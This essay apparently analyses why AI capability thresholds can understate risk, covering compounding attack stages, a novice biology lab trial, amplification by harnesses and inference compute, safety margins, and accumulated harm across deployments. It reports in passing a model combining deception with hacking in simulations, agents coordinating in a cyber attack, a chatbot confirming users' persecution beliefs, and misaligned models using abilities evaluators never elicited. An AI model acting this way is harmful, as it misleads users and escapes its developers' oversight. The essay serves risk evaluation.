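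The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, though the rise from three finishes to six could be partly luck. On the simple model of equal steps, its success rate per step was about 98%, so a gain of two percentage points at each step was enough to double the completion rate. Reliably detecting such a small gain on a single step would take roughly 900 attempts with each model. Tests of separate skills can therefore miss an improvement that matters a great deal over a long chain. AISI also runs shorter exercises that ask a model to find and exploit a particular weakness. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, but AISI notes that even these test specific skills in isolation.

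The range is easier than a real attack in some important ways, since it has no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. At first the model failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment. The later version finished that range too, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

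### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the best evidence comes from a trial in which people did the physical laboratory work. By early 2025, written tests suggested that models could give expert-level help. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew then whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

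*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

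Only 4 of 77 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) managed all three, a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

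If an AI model multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent stages by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. Using a statistical model, the researchers instead estimated a gain of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is some evidence against the idea that modest help compounds from stage to stage. But only nine people completed the sequence, and the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

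The participants' chat logs suggest one reason the help did not compound. People got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A stage where the help is much weaker limits the whole project. The group with access to the models was still ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so more people might have finished with better help at the difficult stages.

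The trial's planning also shows why the stages of a real project are unlikely to be independent. Before it began, the researchers assumed that participants without models would succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. Multiplying these gives 13%. But the researchers expected people who did well at growing cells to do well at producing virus too, and with a moderate correlation between those tasks the figure rose to 18.8%. Independence would have understated the expected completion rate by almost a third. (Both figures turned out to be too high.)

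Even this trial did not test a complete project. Participants did each task separately, with some materials already supplied, and never joined the results into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

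Forecasters expect a gain in laboratory skill to have a smaller effect on the likelihood of an outbreak, because other stages lie between the two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from using models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, and forecasters had already overestimated how many people in the group with models would finish the trial, predicting 27%. Still, it is reasonable to expect the other stages to hold some people back, and a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak would be serious.

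### Several models and specialised tools

An attacker can use a different model for each stage of an attack, so no single model needs to be good at every stage. Suppose three models each have a 0.4 chance of succeeding at a different stage of the factory attack and a 0.1 chance at each of the other two. Alone, each model has a 0.004 chance of completing the project (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1). An attacker who uses the best model for each stage has a 0.064 chance, which is 16 times higher, even though no model crosses a threshold of 0.5 at any stage. Passing work between models may cause errors, but if each of the two handovers succeeds 80% of the time, the chance is still about 0.04, ten times that of any one model.

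*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that testing models one at a time may produce risk estimates that are much too low, and recommends that developers also test how capabilities and models interact.

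Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. In their small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The researchers assume that none of the agents could have produced the analysis alone.

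The argument depends mostly on cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents remains costly, Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to stay sparse and general ability to arrive later. If it becomes cheap, the group's ability could grow gradually or jump when someone introduces better coordination software. Developers might not notice, because no single model would have changed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing thresholds by monitoring what groups of agents can do and how quickly they are improving.

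This is a hypothesis, and the paper offers no experiment in which a group of narrow agents becomes generally capable. Its case for specialisation also rests partly on limits of single models that are already out of date. It puts most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours, but METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours. As single models improve, people have less need to combine weak ones. The argument from cost still holds, since a cheaper model can be good enough for part of a job. Agents also sometimes coordinate without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

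Combining a general model with a specialised tool can mean using the tool at only one stage of a project. Suppose a project has three stages, and a general model has a 0.4 chance of success at each of two stages and a 0.1 chance at the third. Multiplying these gives a 0.016 chance of completing the project. If a tool raises the chance at the weakest stage to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.144, which is nine times as high. The tool may be useless to a novice on its own, because he cannot operate it or interpret its output, but a general model can help with both.

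The laboratory trial provides little evidence about this case, because its participants used general models. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences, a weakness of the models in the trial. They caution that their results may not apply once people add such tools or more convenient software. The maker of a specialised tool may have no frontier safety framework, and the developer of the general model may never test the model with that tool.

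### What end-to-end tests and outcome-based thresholds catch

Defenders of thresholds can reply that many thresholds already concern the whole project. Karnofsky's example, a novice who makes and releases a weapon with a model's help, requires every stage to succeed. The biological thresholds in companies' frameworks are similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most of them depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Amazon's threshold, as of May 2025, required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. In the same brief, the Forum tells developers to treat the relevant abilities as a "constellation" and consider how they interact.

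Some companies use outcome-based thresholds. The developer picks an outcome it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would make any of those scenarios possible. The Frontier Model Forum cites Meta's 2025 framework as its example and suggests that such thresholds could link capability to risk.

A threshold on the whole project corrects the ranking in the three-stage example. With a threshold of a 5% chance of completing the factory attack, the middling model (6.4%) crosses it and the specialist (0.9%) does not. At Karnofsky's 10%, both stay below, but the middling model is close enough that a sensible buffer would include it. The reply is therefore good when one model has all the abilities, provided that developers can test the whole chain.

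Evaluators can test for combinations of capabilities in cybersecurity, at least in simulation. AISI's cyber range shows which models can connect the steps of an attack as well as perform them. Less scripted tests can also reveal combinations across domains. In AISI's supply-chain simulations, evaluators saw GPT-6 Astra combine deception with hacking. They would have learned less from separate tests of persuasion and hacking. But each simulation covers only the routes its designers made possible, so a model that fails in one may succeed by a route that the simulation left out.

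In biology, developers have to work from partial tests, because nobody can safely run the whole chain. Hong and colleagues kept their tasks biologically disconnected for the same reason. A partial test can still support a strong conclusion if it shows that the model has almost no chance of completing a required stage and that attackers have no other way past it. Middling scores at every stage don't support such a conclusion, because evaluators then have to estimate how the stages combine, and their assumptions about dependence between stages and outside help can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

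End-to-end tests catch a general model combined with a specialised tool only if the evaluators include the tool. Some threshold definitions mention tools. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. But this bar is very high, and a less capable combination could still help a person who does some of the work. New tools will also appear after the test, so its result will become outdated.

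Combinations of several companies' models are the hardest to catch, because developers usually test only their own. Outcome-based thresholds do not solve this problem and may hide it. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as testing whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario. If two companies offer models that are equally good at a crucial stage of an attack, neither model uniquely enables it, and both companies could conclude that theirs adds nothing, even though removing both might make the attack much harder.

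A developer can instead estimate how much its model adds to whatever else is available. In the example with three models, withdrawing any one reduces the chance of success from 0.064 to 0.016, so each adds 0.048. This is twelve times the 0.004 that a test of the model alone would show. But to do this, the developer has to know what other companies' models can do, and the estimate changes whenever one of them releases a new model.

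When developers cannot test the whole project, they can set lower thresholds for the separate skills. Raman and colleagues recommend generous margins, such as a threshold halfway to human expert level for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, and suggest treating small gains in capability as a reason to test further. For a project with three independent stages, keeping the chance of completing all of them below 1% requires a threshold of about 0.22 at each stage rather than 0.5. With 32 stages, a threshold of 0.87 would be enough. To choose the margin, a developer therefore has to know roughly how many stages the project has and whether attackers can get help with any of them. If it plans for the shortest plausible route, it will also impose safeguards on many models that could not complete a longer one.

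## Amplification by scaffolds, tools and inference compute

A developer choosing a margin also has to allow for what people will add to the model after testing. Better software, more tools or more computation can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The third premise, that capability measured in testing bounds capability in use, therefore depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the model to perform as well as it can.

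*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to estimate the benefit of fourteen techniques for improving a trained model. It measures each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation the model would have needed to do as well without it. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so many more people could afford to improve a frontier model than to build one.

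These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they note that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. A large gain may also simply reflect how little extra training helps on a particular benchmark. Some of the techniques change the model's weights through fine-tuning. More recent measurements isolate the effect better because they compare the same model under different conditions.

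### How each addition works

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, can run the commands the model writes and return the results. The model can then use a calculator for arithmetic, or run a faulty program, read the error message and fix the fault. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cyber test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

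A harness also controls what earlier information the model can use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task soon produces more than that. A simple harness drops the oldest messages, while a better one uses compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The harness may also keep or discard the model's private reasoning from earlier steps.

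OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of how much these choices can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and players score higher if they need few actions compared with humans. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. The harness also dropped old moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it already used both settings in its own products.

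Longer reasoning lets a model break a problem into steps, try alternatives and catch its own mistakes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller model can outperform a larger one on hard reasoning problems if it uses this extra computation well, though the gain depends on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers. Long runs sometimes make performance worse.

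Several agents can also divide the work. One agent splits the task among copies of itself and then combines their results. Each copy starts with an empty context window and can concentrate on its own part. There is less evidence that this helps. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an agent that can delegate to subagents, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. When researchers tried that kind of agent on a similar set of unsolved mathematical problems, it did no better than a basic agent with few tools.

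### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A tester who gave it a single attempt would probably see a failure.

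The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. In cyber attacks, trying an exploit on the target often shows whether it works. Someone with 50 laboratory protocols, only one of which works, may have to test them all at the bench. If they can test only one, picked at random, their chance of success is 2%, and generating more protocols with the same success rate would not raise it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how much models gain from having their answers checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when the harness indicated whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. The 9.3-point figure still overstates the gain for a user without a checker, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer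 was correct.

Repetition also helps less when a model keeps failing at the same tasks. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a small model trained for security work solved 7.7% of one set of challenges with one attempt each and 9.6% with two. Applying the formula to the average would give 14.8% for two attempts. This is too high because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and a second attempt adds little to either kind.

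Finally, an attacker may not get many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. But this protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

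In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, the same two that had helped Sol. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for a set of games that are not fully public.

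| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a framework had set a threshold at 80% on this test, Astra would have crossed it at every level of reasoning effort with one harness and at none with the other. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Spending more on the Standard harness would not have closed the gap.

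ARC Prize sensibly uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. A threshold test is meant to find the most a model can do, so the higher score is the relevant one. Mixing scores from different harnesses also distorts the apparent speed of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

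ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and most tests are probably less sensitive to memory. Its games require the player to learn the rules from earlier moves, which is difficult when the harness discards reasoning. Strands Agents, a vendor of an open-source harness, claims an even larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 99.95% on its own harness against an official 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games.

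### Measurements in cyber tasks and mathematics

The cyber results are more directly relevant to thresholds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) The average run with the larger budget cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

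AISI later estimated how the token budget affects models' time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate rather than METR's 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

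Fixed token budgets hide models' ability especially on long tasks. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and would need billions for a week's work. A test with a low cap therefore cuts models off partway through the long tasks but not the short ones. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

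Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones did. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that bases its margin on last year's models, or on tests with small budgets, will probably make it too narrow.

Extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), security agents solved more offensive challenges as their budgets rose, because they could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. Larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work. These results come from only one benchmark of each kind, but they are a reason not to assume that cheaper computation will strengthen both sides equally.

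Results in mathematics show more clearly how budgets and repeated attempts interact. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof that a computer can verify, so the benchmark has a perfect checker. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems in one attempt each, with a limit of $300 per problem, while four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems, and the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000.

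Every solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have cut them all off. Repeating attempts helped less. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved none of 63 others in 172 attempts. Overall, 14 of its 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the successes would have covered about 13 problems rather than 5.

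By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a large batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Stronger models may explain much of the difference between 5 and 17, so it does not measure what more spending on Astra would have achieved.

### How a safety margin works

The standard remedy is for the developer to test the model with the best scaffold it knows, estimate how much users could improve its capabilities while it is in service, and set a working threshold below the real one by that amount. Davidson and colleagues recommended this approach in 2023 and cited Anthropic's policy of that year as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose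 AI has its own rules on the first step, elicitation.

A developer can use the formula for repeated attempts to estimate how large a margin it may need. Suppose the real threshold is a 50% chance that an attacker completes a task when he can make 50 attempts and check each one. The working threshold for a single attempt is then 1 − 0.5^(1/50), or about 1.4%. To be 95% confident that the model is below this, the developer would need about 220 attempts without a success. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would cost about $2,200 per task, which is cheap for a company that trains frontier models.

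The developer also has to allow for longer runs than those it tested. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of roughly 5.4 points per doubling. If the real threshold were 30% and attackers could use 50 million tokens, a developer that tested at 2 million would have to set its working threshold at 5%.

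If the price of tokens then halved, attackers could buy 100 million for the same money, and the working threshold would have to fall to about zero, although the steady rate of increase could not continue at such low success rates. Widening the margin would then no longer help, because a short test could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The developer would have to test at a larger budget.

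### Where margins can fail

Setting a margin partly requires forecasting what people will invent. Davidson and colleagues expected some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, to give one-off gains, and others, such as agent software, to keep improving. They suspected that gains from combining techniques would diminish but had too little data to check. Barnett and Thiergart add that a better elicitation method could simultaneously raise the ability that developers watch as a warning sign and the dangerous ability itself, leaving no time to respond.

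The model can also make its own improvements. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness that let it execute code, the model wrote search programs, planners and models of each game, and sometimes small software libraries for a single game. A developer therefore has to forecast the tools a model will build for itself as well as those people will build for it.

As prices fall, more people can afford a long run, and even at current prices an attacker with a modest budget can make many attempts. Karnofsky's novice weapon-maker has $50,000. If he faced a computing task whose results he could check, that would buy about 5,000 runs at AISI's average cost. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%. A tester who ran the same task five or ten times would almost certainly see no successes.

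States can spend much more and hire specialists. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably draw out more of a model's abilities than amateurs can, but may not match a state, whose real skills are secret. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can use versions of the model without safety training and can fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

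Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. All ten models in AISI's shorter cyber exercises were also still improving at 50 million tokens.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies' policies blur this distinction. A policy may set out measures for models that "pose" a severe risk when it can only mean models that the company has assessed as posing one. They want developers to estimate the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability. Without that estimate, outsiders can see from a margin how much improvement the developer has allowed for, but not how likely the allowance is to be too small. The three work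 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but people who don't share that view can still want the estimate. They reviewed policies from 2023 to early 2025, some of which companies have since replaced.

### The case for strong elicitation and retesting

Much of the evidence for amplification comes from tests that left out harness features or inference compute that were already available. OpenAI was using retained reasoning and compaction in its products before it tried them on ARC-AGI-3, and AISI obtained its cyber gains largely by letting models run for longer. A developer that tested with its own best harness and a large budget would have measured both effects before release. Barnett and Thiergart also acknowledge that future agents may need less elaborate scaffolds, in which case an ordinary test would come closer to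 measuring their full ability.

Amplification also appears to have limits. More attempts will not help if a model has no chance of solving a problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before its budget ran out, apparently because the later steps were beyond it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget raised scores by only 0.3 points. On medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that steady gains at large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

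Splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts helped newer models less than older ones. On a set of hard mathematics problems, three recent models did worse that way than with a single long run. If this pattern holds, outsiders will gain less by running a strong model many times, provided that the developer has already tested it in long runs. (The mathematics set had only twelve problems.)

A developer can therefore plot success against budget and look for the point where the curve flattens. This is better evidence than a single score, and AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a test becomes informative. But a curve that flattens on one harness doesn't show that the model would do no better on another. On the Standard harness, Astra scored only 3.4 points higher at the highest setting than at the next-highest, which looks like a model approaching its limit, but it scored above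 98% on the other harness.

Developers can correct these forecasts by retesting when they go wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for new scaffolds among its users, test the model with them, limit how often people can call it, and add safeguards or withdraw it. This works if the developer retests often enough that improvements do not use up the safety margin between tests. The approach is reasonable for misuse by people with modest skill, especially in fields like biology where checking whether an attempt worked is slow, but it is weaker in cybersecurity, where checking is often quick and success rates are still rising at the largest inference compute budgets tested.

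It also does not fully cover a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can retest the model and warn defenders but cannot restrict the model, so the original margin has to cover every later scaffold and every fall in price.

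## Harm that accumulates across many deployments

A wide enough margin can stop one model from causing one catastrophe, but it does much less to prevent harm that builds up over many uses that each do little damage. Capability thresholds also rest on the assumption that evaluators can judge risk one model and one event at a time, which can be false even when a model is actually below every threshold.

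### Four ways harm can build up

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders medicines for hospitals. Occasionally the agent orders the wrong dose at one hospital, for reasons unrelated to errors at other hospitals. The total from these small, independent harms grows in proportion to use. Then an update makes every hospital's agent misread the same drug label. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component.

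During a drug shortage, each hospital's agent might order a little extra to be safe, see supplies fall, and order more, until the drug runs out. Each order is reasonable, but the way the agents interact causes harm. After some years, the hospitals may also have no staff who know how to order medicines, and suppliers may respond to the agents' forecasts rather than to doctors' requests. This slow institutional change can leave the people who depend on the system unable to direct it, even if nothing malfunctions.

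Expected harm is a sum over all deployments, and these mechanisms affect it in different ways. Independent harms can simply be added up, but a threshold doesn't account for the number of deployments. A shared fault raises the expected harm from many deployments at once, and each failure may do more damage because no working system nearby can take over. When agents interact, one agent's behaviour changes the risk from another, so testing either alone gives the wrong answer. Slow change alters the expected harm from deployments over time, for instance by making later failures harder to repair.

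### Rare harms among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per week of coming to serious harm because of it. The expected number of cases is 1,200 a week, or about 62,000 a year.

A developer could hardly detect this before release. If n trials produce no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n, so the developer would need three million user-weeks without a case to show that the weekly risk per user is below one in a million. There could still be up to 1,200 cases a week. To show that there is less than one case a week in total, the developer would need 3.6 billion user-weeks without a case, which is three weeks of use by every user.

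Catastrophe targets would not cover this harm either. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Even if all 62,000 cases were deaths, the chatbot could still meet that target, because each death could be a separate event. California's frontier AI law also counts catastrophic harm per incident.

A large total harm does not by itself show that the chatbot should be withdrawn, because scale multiplies benefits too. The same chatbot might prevent 2,000 cases a week by sending people to a doctor. The relevant comparison is between outcomes with the chatbot and outcomes without it, and that difference is hard to measure.

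### Evidence from users' conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups contained roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

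These are counts of distressed users, and OpenAI did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Any population of 800 million includes many people who are psychotic or suicidal. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI had not measured how many users sought such help.

The counts are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. Suppose that 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector flagged all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.07%, and more than half of the flagged users would have shown no such signs. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

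Still, even a small flaw in the model's replies could affect many people. If a bad reply seriously harmed one in a thousand of the users with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,200 people a week. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its own guidelines by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. However, the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and a fall in poor replies doesn't measure how many people were better off.

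In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave a user with false beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges, and the users appeared to send them.

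The ratings mostly measure potential because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. Some users did return to say that they regretted sending messages that did not sound like them. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

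Users also rated these conversations higher than average. The harm could therefore accumulate, because a company that trains its model on users' ratings may reinforce the pattern, and satisfied customers do not complain. But the researchers acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to advice, and deferring is not always harmful.

### When a shared model fails

Common-cause failure can leave the average number of failures unchanged and make the worst week far worse. Suppose N systems each fail in a given week with probability p, and any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever ρ is. Each system contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p), so the variance is

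Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical week departs from the average. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have ordering systems that each fail in 1% of weeks. In one version, their faults are unrelated. In the other, half of all failures come from a fault in a shared model. That fault appears in 1% of weeks and gives each hospital's system a 50% chance of failing.

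| | Unrelated faults | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per week | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in an ordinary week | about 10 | about 5 |
| Failures in the worst week in a hundred | about 18 | about 500 |
| Correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0.245 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 49 |

Neighbouring hospitals can take the patients when ten hospitals fail, but not when 500 do, so the total harm rises even though the average number of failures does not. The shared model also looks safer most of the time. A whole year has a 59% chance of passing without a bad week (0.99^52), and in such a year the hospitals would see half as many failures as with unrelated systems.

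With more users, a much smaller correlation is enough to make the weekly total vary widely. In the chatbot example, suppose half of the harm comes from faulty updates that affect one week in a hundred. An ordinary week then has about 600 cases and a bad week about 60,000, while the average is still 1,200. The correlation between any two users is 0.000024, too small to detect by comparing pairs of users, but it raises the standard deviation of the weekly total from 35 cases to about 5,900.

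*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives reasons to expect such correlation. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share their biases and security flaws. Different companies' models may also fail together because they learn from much of the same data. Some newer developers have trained strong models more cheaply, which could bring more variety.

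Sharing a model also has advantages. One widely used model may get more testing than a hundred obscure ones, and its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. Whether fewer failures on average justify the risk of many at once depends on how many simultaneous failures people can cope with. Capability thresholds miss this risk, since a faulty update can make a weak model fail everywhere as easily as a strong one.

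### Persuasion in one direction

The same reasoning applies to influence over people's opinions, which OpenAI's framework no longer tracks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people, run by researchers from Oxford, AISI and two other universities. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

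The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the model that had beaten them did not significantly help the debaters. When the researchers made the model write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, so the models seem to have won mainly by supplying more material. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

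In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control, a conversation with Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

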